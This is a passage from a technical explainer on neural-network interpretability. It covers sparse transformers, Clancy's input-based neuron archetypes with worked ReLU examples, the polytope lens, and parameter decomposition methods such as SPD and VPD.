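for the few neurons that the router selects, where wᵢ and vᵢ are a neuron's read and write directions. These models made better predictions than dense models given the same amount of computation. Adding ReLU, GELU or Swish to the neurons made them worse, raising perplexity from 18.2 to between 20.6 and 21.1. Selection can therefore replace the activation function altogether. In a small model trained on TinyStories, characters' names activated similar sets of neurons, and pronouns activated sets close to those. This is evidence that the combinations have meaning, but it leaves open whether each neuron does.

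### What each limit discourages

If cats and car fronts rarely appear together, a limit on active neurons, such as TopK, does not discourage a neuron that responds to both, because it counts as only one active neuron at a time. TopK discourages spreading one feature over many neurons, since they would all count towards the limit at once. A limit on weights discourages the cat and car neuron because it needs connections to detectors of fur and whiskers as well as wheels and windscreens. Routing separates the two meanings only if cats and cars go to different experts.

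| Limit | What it mainly discourages | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Active neurons | Spreading a feature over many neurons | About eight times the width, in the Sparse Transformer |
| Nonzero weights | Neurons that need many separate connections | 100 to 1,000 times the computation |
| Experts per token | Mixing features that go to different experts | Usually none, since routing saves computation |

Sparse weights and sparse activations seem to work best together. Gao and colleagues found that sparse weights let more neurons be active at once without becoming polysemantic. Some activation sparsity also helped their models, but too much worsened the trade-off between the models' ability and the simplicity of their circuits.

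The Sparse Transformer probably avoided the problem that Bricken and colleagues found because it had many neurons and was trained on simple text. If so, its narrower versions with K = 8 should have more polysemantic neurons, and so should a model of the same width trained on more varied text. The researchers have released all 35 models, so others can already test the first prediction.

### What these networks reveal about ordinary ones

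A sparse and a dense model can predict text equally well with very different neurons, so a network's task and performance don't determine its units. Finding clean neurons in the sparse model therefore doesn't show that the dense one has the same features in superposition.

Gao and colleagues compared the losses of sparse and dense models on each token. The correlation between a sparse and a dense model was 0.93, almost the same as the 0.94 between two dense models with different random starting weights. The same tokens are evidently difficult for both kinds of model, but the models could still compute their answers in different ways.

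The researchers trained a sparse model together with bridges, which translate between its internal states and those of an existing dense model. They changed the component that records the type of quotation mark in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model's activations. This made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar change to a component that helps predict colons had a weaker effect. These results show that the dense model contains usable versions of some of the same information, but training rewards the sparse model for being easy to translate, so the match doesn't show that it would have learned the same units on its own.

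The Sparse Transformer allows a more direct test. Researchers could train a transcoder on the dense model with the same loss, then run both models on the same stories and check whether the transcoder's items fire on the same tokens as the sparse neurons. A close match would suggest that the dense model computes with similar features and mixes them across its neurons. A poor match would be harder to interpret, because the transcoder only partly recovered even the sparse model's own neurons.

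## A bottom-up model based on a neuron's inputs and firing frequency

Most methods for finding units start from a neuron's activations or from a dictionary learned from those activations. A researcher can also start from the neuron's inputs and find which inputs occur together, which of them can switch the neuron on, and whether the neuron fires more or less often than they do.

Joshua Clancy proposed a model of this kind in *What's in the box?!*, a post of 29 February 2024 on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research. Clancy, who has a master's degree in data science, described the post as a personal project and reasoned from general principles and invented examples, without experiments. The model includes explicit criteria for when to divide a neuron, keep it whole or group it with others.

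### Inouts

Clancy's basic term, "inout", means any set of parameters that maps inputs to outputs. Two of a neuron's weights together with its bias form an inout. A whole neuron, a layer and the entire network are also inouts, so inouts can contain other inouts. The smallest, which Clancy calls a base inout, has one input, one weight and one bias.

This term is deliberately broad. It lets a researcher consider parts of different sizes without assuming that the neuron is the right unit, but it doesn't itself identify any units. The narrower term is the representational inout, whose output stands for "a defined set of variation that is differentiated from surrounding variation". It may be smaller than a neuron, or it may be a large group of neurons that together represent the positions of the pieces on a chessboard. Clancy excludes groupings that merely place separate pathways side by side.

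A representational inout is close to a unit of representation, but it includes the parameters that produce the output as well as the output. The definition does not specify what must do the differentiating. An observer can distinguish "cat or car" from everything else, so on this wording alone, a neuron that responds to both would have one meaning. Clancy addresses this problem later by looking at how other neurons use the output.

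### Connected and separated inputs

Suppose a neuron in an image network has some inputs that detect parts of cars and others that detect parts of cat legs. Clancy calls inputs situationally connected if they significantly influence the neuron at the same time, and situationally separated if they do so at different times. The car inputs are connected to one another and separated from the cat inputs. Each group, with its weights and the shared bias, is a candidate for an inout smaller than the neuron. Later neurons can distinguish the two uses if detectors of a cat's face, body and tail are also active.

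Inputs in the same group can combine in several ways. The following neuron, whose inputs are each on (1) or off (0), has an example of each:

ReLU(2p + q + r + 3u − 2s − 2)

| Inputs that are on | Weighted sum plus bias | Output |
|---|---|---|
| p | 0 | 0 |
| q and r | 0 | 0 |
| p and q | 1 | 1 |
| p and r | 1 | 1 |
| u | 1 | 1 |
| p, q and s | −1 | 0 |

Inputs p and q are complementary because neither fires the neuron alone, but together they do. Inputs q and r are substitutes because either one fires the neuron when combined with p. Among these three inputs, p is required because q and r cannot fire the neuron without it. Input u is standalone because it can fire the neuron by itself, and s is inhibitory. These labels depend on which other inputs are on. For example, p is not required when u is on.

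Clancy's post starts from the finding that a layer can represent more features than it has neurons, and infers that a feature can be smaller than a neuron. That does not follow, because superposition can spread a feature over many neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses that superposition is also different from a neuron having several meanings. Separate groups of inputs can explain how one neuron comes to have two uses, but not how a layer stores thousands of overlapping directions.

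### Three measurements

Clancy proposes three measurements for each neuron. The first finds which inputs act together. A researcher goes through the training data and counts the situations in which the neuron is active, T. For each input, the researcher then counts how many of those situations also have a significant signal from that input, C. The input's situational frequency is

C / T

An input counts as significant if the earlier neuron that sends it is active. A clustering program then groups the inputs that tend to be active together when the receiving neuron fires.

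The second measurement is how strongly each input affects the neuron. The researcher multiplies each input's average value by its weight and compares the results within a group. The researcher also has to compare these average contributions with the bias, because on the same data they would be identical for the all-of and any-of neurons.

The third measurement compares how often the neuron's output is significant with the average for its inputs.

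The full results would be too complicated to reason about, so Clancy keeps only the extremes. The inputs are either connected or separated, each has a low or high impact, and the output is significant less often than the inputs, as often as them, or more often. This makes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations, most of which Clancy rules out as impossible or useless.

The reasoning is easiest to follow if "low impact" means that an input cannot fire the neuron alone and "high impact" means that it can. Separated low-impact inputs never fire the neuron, which rules out three combinations. Separated high-impact inputs each fire it at different times, so the output's frequency is the sum of the inputs' frequencies and must exceed their average, which rules out two more. Connected high-impact inputs all fire the neuron at the same times, so the frequency stays the same, which rules out another two. Clancy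 holds that connected low-impact inputs can't make the output more frequent than the inputs, which rules out one more. Clancy calls the remaining four combinations archetypes.

| Archetype | Inputs | Impact of each input | Output compared with inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid structure 1 | Connected | Low | Equally often |
| Fluid structure 2 | Connected | High | Equally often |
| Detection structure | Connected | Low | Less often |
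| Trigger structure | Separated | High | More often |

The post's descriptions of the trigger structure conflict. In the list of archetypes, the output is more frequent than the inputs, but in a parenthesis right after the list, it is less frequent. The parenthesis repeats the wording of the detection structure's entry, so it is probably a copying error. The list is correct, because a neuron that fires in response to any of several separate inputs must fire more often than each of them.

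### Ten situations

Here are three neurons, observed in the same ten situations. The first fires only when a, b and c are all on, the second fires when any of d, e and f is on, and the third adds g and h:

detection = ReLU(a + b + c − 2.5)

trigger = ReLU(d + e + f)

fluid = ReLU(g + h)

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
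| b | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| c | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| **Detection neuron fires** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| d | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| e | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| f | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **Trigger neuron fires** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| g | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
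| h | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| **Fluid neuron fires** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The measurements for the three neurons are as follows.

| Neuron | T | C for each input | C/T for each input | Change in frequency from inputs to output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 3 | 3 | 1 | Falls from 6 to 3 |
| Trigger | 6 | 2 | ⅓ | Rises from 2 to 6 |
| Fluid | 5 | 5 | 1 | Stays at 5 |

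The situational frequency C/T separates the trigger neuron from the other two but is 1 for both the detection and fluid neurons. Only the change in frequency distinguishes those two. The fluid neuron here is Clancy's second type, because either g or h alone could fire it. With a bias of −1.5, it would need both and belong to the first type, but it would still fire in the same five situations.

### What each archetype might do

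Clancy suggests a purpose for each archetype. A detection structure suits pattern recognition because it fires only for a particular combination, such as the arcs that make up a circle. A chain of these structures would respond to rarer and rarer patterns.

Clancy suggests several uses for trigger structures. A neuron could respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces, by taking one input for each orientation. It could represent a category such as fruit, with an input for each kind. It could also start a response useful in many circumstances, such as walking. Finally, a trigger could change how other neurons interpret the input, as when recognising a face makes it easier to identify a half-hidden eye.

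Fluid structures carry continuous quantities. A single structure means little alone, but a group can represent a ball's position, for example, and convert it into the hand position needed to catch it. The clusters of addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B resemble such groups, but whether they are fluid structures in Clancy's sense depends on how often they and their inputs fire.

### Neurons that fit the wrong archetype

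Small changes to the example produce neurons that the archetypes describe incorrectly. Suppose a bias of −1.5 makes a neuron fire when at least two of a, b and c are on. It fires in situations 1 to 6, so its frequency is 6, the same as that of its inputs. No single input can make it fire, and the inputs often occur together, so it counts as a fluid structure. But it takes a majority vote of its inputs instead of passing on a continuous quantity, and it doesn't fire in three situations where one of its inputs is on. Inputs and output can therefore have the same frequency without being significant in the same situations.

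This neuron would fire more often than each of its inputs if they overlapped slightly differently. If a, b and c are still on six times each and all together three times, but exactly two of them are on in four situations instead of three, the neuron fires seven times. Clancy rules out this combination of connected inputs, low impact and rising frequency, but it is impossible only when there are two inputs or when the inputs always coincide.

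A related problem is that "connected" is ambiguous. If it means that the inputs are always on together, a detection structure can't exist, because a neuron that needs all of them would fire exactly as often as they do. If it means that they are on together whenever the neuron fires, which is what C/T measures, the inputs of any all-of neuron are connected by definition, even if they are statistically independent. The measurement then reflects the neuron's bias rather than the data, so it only partly meets Clancy's aim that each measurement add information the others can't supply.

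A simple fix is to measure how often inputs occur together in all situations, including those where the neuron is silent. Inputs a and b occur together in four of the eight situations where at least one of them is on, which gives a value of ½. The value is 0 for d and e, and 1 for g and h. The three archetypes then get different values, and a researcher could keep these values instead of sorting them into two categories.

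In the question post *Can we isolate neurons that recognize features*, Clancy guessed that the relation between input and output is nearly linear for neurons that represent things, but not for neurons that transform data. In the example, ReLU changes the detection neuron's sum in seven of the ten situations, the majority neuron's in four, and the fluid neuron's in none. Linearity therefore distinguishes the majority neuron from the fluid neuron, which firing frequency could not do. But the guess conflicts with the model, because the detection neuron is the clearest example of recognition and also the least linear of the three.

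ReLU never changes the trigger neuron's sum either. Because d, e and f never occur together, their sum is already 1 when any of them is on and 0 otherwise. ReLU(x + y) is a fluid structure if x and y always occur together and a trigger structure if they never do. The same weights can therefore fit either archetype, and only the data can then tell us which one it is.

### When separated inputs share one meaning

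Separated inputs alone are not enough to divide a neuron into several units. The trigger neuron has three separated inputs. If d detects a red light, e a pedestrian and f a fallen tree, and the neuron's only effect is to make a car brake, then it has one meaning, "brake", with three causes. Clancy makes the same point using a similar case with five inputs and one behaviour.

The proposed solution is to examine the neurons that receive the output. After grouping the inputs, the researcher checks which groups can fire the neuron, and then whether each later neuron responds differently depending on which group caused the firing. If a later neuron responds in the same way to several groups, Clancy assumes that it does not distinguish between them.

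Call the trigger neuron's activation n, and suppose that two later neurons read it:

brake = ReLU(n)

wait for green = ReLU(n + k − 1)

where k is on only at a junction with traffic lights. In this example, that means situations 1 and 2. The brake neuron is active in all six situations where n is 1, so it treats the three causes alike. The other neuron is active only in situations 1 and 2, so it treats the red light separately. If the network contains both, the look-ahead gives two answers. One reasonable conclusion is that n has a single meaning for braking and contributes to a more specific unit elsewhere, but the model has no rule for combining the answers.

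The definition of a representational inout left out this requirement of use. The requirement resembles the causal test for splitting a neuron by context, and it also needs an intervention. The brake neuron might be active at a red light because of an input other than n, so the researcher has to set n to zero in each group of situations and see what changes.

Clancy recognises two weaknesses. Later neurons respond by degrees, and another input may cancel the effect of one group, so the differences may be hard to detect. The network might also distinguish the groups only several layers later, which Clancy hopes is rare. This second problem is worse in a transformer, where every later layer reads the residual stream. More than 200,000 later MLP neurons might use the output of a neuron halfway through Llama-3.1-8B. Redundancy is also a problem. Removing one of the six neurons that help choose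 a word after *an* usually changes almost nothing, so the look-ahead could wrongly suggest that such a neuron is never useful.

Clancy therefore adds some rules of thumb. A group is more likely to have its own meaning if it combines several inputs than if it is a standalone input. Separated groups are more likely to share a meaning in parts of the network where triggers should be common. The first rule has at least one apparent exception, the neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that helps to produce *John* in two unrelated contexts. Recognising either context presumably takes several inputs, but the neuron's known effect is the same in both.

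The post also suggests checking the results against a learned dictionary like that of Bricken and colleagues. If two groups of inputs give a neuron different meanings, different dictionary items should be active in the two sets of situations. Finding different items would not be conclusive, though, because the dictionary describes the whole layer and the difference might come from other neurons whose activity also changes between those situations.

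### The missing threshold

All three measurements depend on when a signal counts as significant, and Clancy gives no rule for deciding this. The choice of threshold can change a neuron's archetype. Suppose the inputs g and h vary in strength, and the fluid neuron outputs 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 in its five situations. It fires five times with a threshold of 0.1, but only three times with a threshold of 0.5. If its inputs still count as significant in all five situations, the higher threshold makes it look like a detection structure.

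No fixed threshold can solve this, because a ReLU neuron's weights can be rescaled without changing what the network does. If rescaling made these activations 10 times as large, all five would exceed 0.5 and the neuron would be fluid again.

Setting the threshold separately for each neuron removes the effect of scale but can also hide differences in firing frequency. Network Dissection, for example, counted a unit as active when its activation was in the top 0.5 percent of its own values. Under that rule, every neuron would have the same frequency, so the third measurement would never show a change.

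Zero is a better threshold for ReLU because rescaling never moves an activation across it, but it counts very weak activations, which may be interference. Another option, which suits Clancy's emphasis on usefulness, is to count an activation as significant if removing it changes the network's loss by more than a set amount. This test also doesn't depend on scale, and it gives different neurons different frequencies. However, it requires ablating every neuron in every situation, or estimating the effect from gradients, and it would undercount the significant activations of neurons that other neurons can compensate for.

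### Other activation functions and negative weights

The model mostly assumes ReLU, and Clancy notes that other activation functions would need a different treatment. Zero doesn't work as a threshold for GELU or Swish, because their outputs are almost never exactly zero. For a gated neuron, researchers would need to measure how often each sign of the activation occurs, and perhaps how often each combination of signs of the two readings occurs.

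Inputs also need redefining, because an MLP neuron in a transformer receives the residual stream and has no direct connections to earlier neurons. The nearest equivalent is the amount an earlier component adds to the neuron's sum. Knittel and Pfister's ranking could narrow down these components, but it would still leave about a thousand to group in the middle of GPT-2 small.

Leaving out inhibition matters even for ReLU. Clancy describes inhibitory inputs but drops them when reducing each input's impact to low or high. Suppose we add an input s to the detection neuron, with a weight of −2, and s is on only in situation 3. The neuron now fires twice instead of three times. Since s is never on when the neuron fires, C is 0 and the situational frequency of s is 0/2 = 0, so s looks as though it has no influence even though it prevents a third of the neuron's activations.

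Such inputs can be essential to what a neuron represents. The neuron for verbs of speech that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim studied, for example, might have responded to a broader class of verbs without the weights that lowered its sum on *thought*. To include inhibition, a researcher could count the situations in which an input changes whether the neuron fires, instead of only those in which the neuron fires. By this measure, s influences the neuron in one situation.

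### How many meanings can a neuron have?

Clancy expects a neuron to combine at most two or three groups of inputs with different meanings, but says this needs testing. Several later counts are higher, but they measure different things. Some come from automatic methods that group the text that activates a neuron, which have given neurons an average of two to six descriptions, or a fixed five. These groups may all have the same effect on later neurons, in which case Clancy would count them as one meaning. Another figure, about 150 sparse neurons for each dense neuron, measures how one network's neurons correspond to another's.

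The modes Tigges and colleagues identified are a closer match because they reflect how later neurons use the output. Most neurons had a single or dominant mode, which is consistent with Clancy's limit.

Superposition would make a limit of three meanings per neuron harder to defend. The main dictionary of Bricken and colleagues had 4,096 items for a layer of 512 neurons. If each item were a separate feature that used only one neuron, the average neuron would need eight meanings. Spreading features over several neurons would raise that average. But many items may be fragments or combinations of the same features, which is plausible given how items split as dictionaries grow. The dictionary therefore conflicts with the limit only if most of its items are separate features that the network uses.

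### Predictions that researchers could test now

Clancy wrote in 2024 that testing the predictions would require new software. Researchers can now test several of them, at least approximately, with tools that rank a neuron's inputs, block connections and trace effects.

The simplest test uses a known circuit in InceptionV1, in which separate neurons for dog heads facing left and right feed a neuron that responds to both. Clancy predicts that the combining neuron is a trigger structure. A researcher could record how often each input is active, how often both are active at the same position in an image, and how often the combining neuron fires. If each input is active at 1 percent of positions and they never coincide, the combining neuron should fire at about 2 percent. It should also fire for either orientation when the researcher removes the other input. InceptionV1 suits this test because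 its neurons use ReLU and take input directly from earlier neurons.

More broadly, Clancy predicts that the proportions of the archetypes change with depth. Before a point in the network that Clancy calls the signifier divide, neurons are easier to describe by what they recognise in the input, and after it, by what they do to the output. Detection structures should be more common before the divide. Trigger structures should cluster early in the network, where they discard irrelevant differences such as orientation, and again at the divide, where many situations lead to the same response.

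Some evidence supports the general idea of a divide. In the language models that Gurnee and colleagues studied, neurons that promote particular tokens became common from about halfway through the network. But this doesn't test the archetypes, and we would also expect it under other accounts of how networks work. Testing them would require calculating the change in frequency and the overlap between inputs for every neuron, then comparing the layers.

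That comparison needs a control, because the average firing rate can differ between layers for reasons unrelated to the archetypes. If neurons in one layer fire less often than those in the layer before, many will look like detection structures. A researcher could shuffle the situations in which each input is on, independently of the others, and recalculate the neuron's output. This preserves the weights and how often each input is on, but removes any tendency for the inputs to be on together. If the inputs were independent, the detection neuron in the example would fire in 0.6³ = 21.6 percent of situations instead of 30 percent, and the trigger neuron would fire in 48.8 percent instead of 60 percent. The difference between the original and shuffled rates shows how much the neuron's firing rate depends on which inputs occur together.

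The Sparse Transformer is unsuitable for this test because it has the same limit on active neurons in every layer, which keeps the average firing frequency almost the same at every depth. If some neurons fire less often in deeper layers, others there must fire more often, whatever they represent. The weight-sparse transformers are more promising because their neurons have relatively few connections, but their limit on activations could have a similar effect.

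Clancy also predicts that detection structures beyond the divide respond to combinations of planned outputs, for example by suppressing "turn left" and "turn right" when both are active. The suppression neurons near the end of GPT-2 are good candidates for such structures. A researcher could find the earlier neurons that activate a suppression neuron and check whether it fires only when those neurons promote competing tokens. If it fires whenever any one of them promotes a token it suppresses, it is weakening a single prediction rather than resolving a conflict.

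The predictions about fluid structures are harder to test, because a fluid structure's meaning is supposed to belong to a group of neurons and the model has no method for finding the group's members. Researchers could start with groups found in other ways, such as the addition neurons, and check whether those neurons show little change in frequency between input and output. Even a positive result would need a comparison with other neurons in the same layer, because a neuron that makes a sharp distinction can also leave the frequency unchanged, as the majority neuron does.

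## Models that start from linear regions or from weights

Clancy's inouts can be smaller or larger than a neuron, but every measurement that identifies them starts from one neuron and its inputs. Two other approaches don't start from a neuron. The polytope lens sorts inputs by the linear function the network applies to them, and parameter decomposition divides up the network's weights.

### Regions where a network is linear

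Consider a network with one input and two ReLU neurons:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

| Input | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| x below 0 | off | off | 0 |
| x between 0 and 1 | on | off | x |
| x above 1 | on | on | x − (x − 1) = 1 |

The network clips x between 0 and 1, which neither neuron does alone. The first neuron's output has no upper limit, and the second only measures how far x exceeds 1. The two neurons divide the inputs into three regions, and the output is a straight line in each. A fourth region, with only the second neuron on, is impossible because x would have to be both below 0 and above 1.

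Every ReLU network works this way. Let D be a matrix with a 1 on its diagonal for each neuron that is on and 0 everywhere else. A network with one layer of neurons then computes

f(x) = W₂D(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

D stays the same until some neuron switches on or off, so within a region the network is a fixed linear map plus a constant. In the example, both input weights are 1 and the output weights are 1 and −1. For inputs between 0 and 1, D keeps only the first neuron, which gives a slope of 1. For inputs above 1, it keeps both, which gives a slope of 1 − 1 = 0. With more inputs, the regions are polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides. Later layers add boundaries that bend where they cross those of earlier layers.

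*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) proposes describing networks by these regions. It labels each region with a list of 1s and 0s that records which neurons are on across several layers. Neighbouring regions differ in the state of only one neuron, so the network treats their inputs similarly unless that neuron has very large weights. The paper's proposed unit is a group of nearby regions with similar linear maps.

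The argument for regions over directions is that the effect of a direction can depend on its strength. In the example, doubling x from 0.4 to 0.8 doubles the output, but doubling it again to 1.6 raises the output only to 1. Similarly, when Black and colleagues scaled up one layer's activations in InceptionV1 for a picture of a cougar, without changing their direction, the network's classification changed to cheetah.

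### Do the regions match meanings?

If regions carry meaning, inputs in nearby regions should have something in common. Black and colleagues clustered activation vectors from InceptionV1 and GPT-2 small, and most groups had one recognisable theme, such as a kind of animal, strings of DNA or an emotional state. Clustering the codes also produced groups with recognisable themes, although a code omits how strongly each neuron is active. One group contained decimal points in numbers, and another contained phrases about spans of time.

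This is weak evidence for regions, because similar inputs tend to have similar activation vectors whatever the units are. A stronger test would be to check whether the meanings of one polysemantic direction fall in different regions. The researchers examined 64 directions found in GPT-2 small by non-negative matrix factorisation, but each seemed to have largely one meaning. Some directions therefore appear to keep their meaning across many regions.

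The researchers also expected more boundaries between images of different classes than between images of the same class. For each pair of images, they calculated

density = number of neurons that differ between the codes / distance between the activation vectors

In InceptionV1, the density was slightly higher for images of different classes. The difference grew towards the output and was absent in an untrained network. This fits the prediction, but we would expect a similar result if single neurons were the units, since images of different classes would then activate different neurons.

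Black and colleagues' third prediction was that scaling an activation vector up or down would change the network's answer mainly where boundaries were dense. They consider this only partly confirmed. Shrinking the vector took it through a dense band of boundaries about halfway to zero, but enlarging it often changed the answer where there were few boundaries. This is possible because the top answer can change inside a single region. For example, if one class has a logit of 2s and another has s + 1, where s is the scale, the top class changes at s = 1 without any neuron switching.

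### Too many regions

N ReLU neurons can have at most 2ᴺ on/off patterns. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proves a more general limit of kᴺ for activation functions made of k straight pieces, and shows that the inputs with a given pattern always form a convex polytope. Often many of the patterns can't occur. Ten neurons that read two inputs can divide the input space into at most 56 regions, each with one pattern, but with ten inputs all 1,024 patterns can occur. A thousand neurons can have up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns, a 302-digit number, far too many for a dataset to contain an example of each.

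Clustering reduces the number but puts each input in only one cluster, so a photograph of a duck on a sunny day can't be in both a duck cluster and a sunny-day cluster. If 20 features can each be present or absent independently, covering every combination takes more than a million clusters but only 20 directions. Black and colleagues acknowledge that clustering is like using a dictionary in which only one item can be active at a time. In an online discussion of the work, Lee Sharkey, one of the researchers, suggested looking for directions in the space of codes instead. Sharkey expected these directions to interact, so that adding them together would not always work.

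Another objection in that discussion was that rescaling in transformers depends on everything in the residual stream. A feature whose meaning depended on its region could therefore lose that meaning when something unrelated appeared, so training should favour meaningful directions. Sharkey found this reasonable but replied that a network can have both meaningful directions and meaningful regions. For example, if every boundary passes through zero, changing a vector's length never moves it into another region.

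A more basic objection is that every ReLU network has linear regions, even one with random weights. Studying regions is therefore useful only if they explain what a network has learned better than directions do. The researchers themselves were unsure whether the gains were worth the added complexity.

### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition writes the network's weights as a sum of components, chosen so that each input needs only a few of them. The two linear neurons a₁ = s + t and a₂ = s − t show how this works. With one row for each neuron and a semicolon between rows, their weights can be split in two ways:

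[1, 1; 1, −1] = [1, 1; 0, 0] + [0, 0; 1, −1]

[1, 1; 1, −1] = [1, 0; 1, 0] + [0, 1; 0, −1]

The upper line gives each neuron its own component, and an input that contains only s needs both components. The lower line gives each feature its own component, and the same input needs only the component for s, because the other component multiplies t, which is zero. Each component in the lower line contains part of both neurons, so a component can be smaller than a neuron in one sense and still span several neurons.

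Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced a method for learning such components, called attribution-based parameter decomposition. It treats all the weights as one long list θ and learns components P₁, P₂ and so on, each as long as θ. Training minimises three losses:

- Faithfulness is the mean squared difference between θ and the sum of all the components.
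- Minimality is the difference between the network's output and the output when only the k most important components remain. The method estimates importance from gradients.
- Simplicity is Σ λᵖ over the active components, with p below 1. The λs are singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of its independent directions.

The simplicity loss favours components that use few directions and few layers. Without it, a single component could contain the whole network and satisfy the other two losses perfectly.

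The researchers tested the method on small networks in which they thought they knew the right components. One was Elhage and colleagues' toy model of superposition, in which a feature's column of W affects the output only when that feature is present in the input. With 40 features in 10 dimensions, the learned components had an average cosine similarity of 0.996 with these columns, but were about 6 percent too short.

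Another test used the 50-neuron network, trained on 100 functions, that started the dispute about computation in superposition. The method found one component for each function, and each component was spread over several neurons. When the researchers split the neurons between two layers, components spanned both layers, though more of them mixed two functions.

The method was impractical for larger networks. Because every component is as large as the network, the computation required could grow with the square of the number of weights in the worst case. The results were also sensitive to settings such as k, which researchers have to choose without knowing how many components an input needs.

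### Testing components by removing them at random

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed both problems. They split each weight matrix into simpler pieces called subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

Subcomponent c reads one direction, v_c, and writes one direction, u_c. For a matrix with 3,072 rows and 768 columns, a subcomponent takes 3,840 numbers to specify, whereas a full-sized component takes about 2.4 million.

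They replace the choice of k with a small network that predicts each subcomponent's causal importance g, from 0 to 1, on each input. During training, they multiply each subcomponent by a random number between g and 1 and penalise any change in the output. This leaves a subcomponent intact if g = 1 and scales it by anything from 0 to 1 if g = 0. A second loss, Σ gᵖ, keeps the importances low. A third makes the subcomponents add up to the original weights, and a fourth repeats the random test on one layer at a time.

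Random multipliers are a stricter test than removing all the unimportant subcomponents at once. Suppose two subcomponents have equal and opposite effects. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so the method has to count both as important.

For the clipped function, these losses favour one subcomponent for the input weights, which sends x to both neurons, and one for the output weights, which subtracts the second activation from the first. Neither subcomponent is needed when x is negative. When x is 2, the input weights could shrink by half without changing the output, so their importance is ½. The two subcomponents do the clipping together, so one component that spans both neurons can represent a function that neither neuron computes alone.

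On the toy model with 40 features, the average cosine rose to 1.000 and the lengths were within about 1 percent. The new method also corrected an earlier result. Braun and colleagues had divided the output weights of the 50-neuron network into about 100 components, one for each function. Bushnaq and colleagues found 50 subcomponents that were all needed together, which means that the whole matrix is one component. They blamed the earlier result on a bad choice of k. Even in a toy model, the wrong settings can produce components that look sensible. The new method also produces roughly one subcomponent per function if the penalty on importance is too strong, although the network's output then becomes less accurate.

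### Decomposing a language model

Earlier work on language models applied the stochastic method to a single layer of GPT-2 small. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a newer version, VPD, to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. VPD draws random multipliers and also searches for the ones that damage the output most.

VPD also penalises subcomponents that are important too often. If a red light, a pedestrian and a fallen tree each occur in two of ten situations, the input weights of the neuron that makes a car brake for any of them could form one subcomponent that is important six times or three that are important twice each. The older penalty is the same for both. The new penalty is proportional to F × log₂(1 + F) for a subcomponent that is fully important F times, which gives 16.8 for the single subcomponent and 9.5 for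 the three together.

The researchers added this penalty because some subcomponents seemed to take part in two unrelated computations. The penalty should help separate a polysemantic neuron's cat weights from its car weights, but it also favours splitting the braking neuron, whose activation has only one meaning. Braun and colleagues had described components as steps in a network's algorithm, not as representations of properties of the input. In the braking neuron, three such steps lead to one representation, so a list of subcomponents is not necessarily a list of units of representation.

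The researchers allowed 38,912 subcomponents across 24 weight matrices. About 10,000 were used, and on average 205 had some importance at each token. The table shows how well the model predicts text with different subcomponents. The last column gives how much of the full model's original training it took to reach the same loss.

| Weights used | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
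| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Less important subcomponents reduced at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The important subcomponents therefore preserve much of what the model does, but not the improvements from the last 88 percent of its training. The gap is larger when a search deliberately looks for damaging combinations of subcomponents. After 20 steps of search, the divergence from the original predictions was 0.83, slightly more than if the model had halved the probability of a token it was originally certain of. After 160 steps it was 25. Subcomponents that the method labels unimportant can evidently ruin the predictions in some combinations, although the researchers argue that a good decomposition need not withstand every such search.

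VPD made better predictions than transcoders with the same number of active items. This advantage disappeared when the methods had matching training objectives, but VPD did better on tests that differed from its training. A language model was also given five passages and asked to pick the one that did not activate a given item. It did about as well for VPD's subcomponents, with importances below 0.1 ignored, as for the items in ordinary transcoders.

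Unlike most methods for MLP neurons, VPD also works on attention layers. One pair of subcomponents makes several attention heads attend to recent tokens, and removing one of the two sharply reduced that attention.

Changing a component should change the behaviour it supports. The researchers edited the model's weights by hand to alter its predictions about emotions. In *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project on the same model, results improved when training adjusted only one subcomponent, whose label mentioned only German. Both demonstrations are small, but they test the network's own weights, which an edit to a transcoder would not do.

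### How the two approaches compare

| | Polytope lens | Parameter decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Takes as given | The layers and which neurons are on | The weight matrices and a set of inputs |
| Output | Groups of regions with similar linear maps | Parts of the weights, and the inputs that need them |
| What is unique | The regions, but not the groups | The total weights, but not always the parts |
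| Gated neurons | No longer linear within a region | Splits each set of weights separately |
| Main cost | Making sense of a huge number of regions | Training a decomposition of the whole model |

Both approaches still depend on neurons to some extent. The polytope lens uses them to define its boundaries, and parameter decomposition relies on the division into layers because it measures simplicity one matrix at a time.

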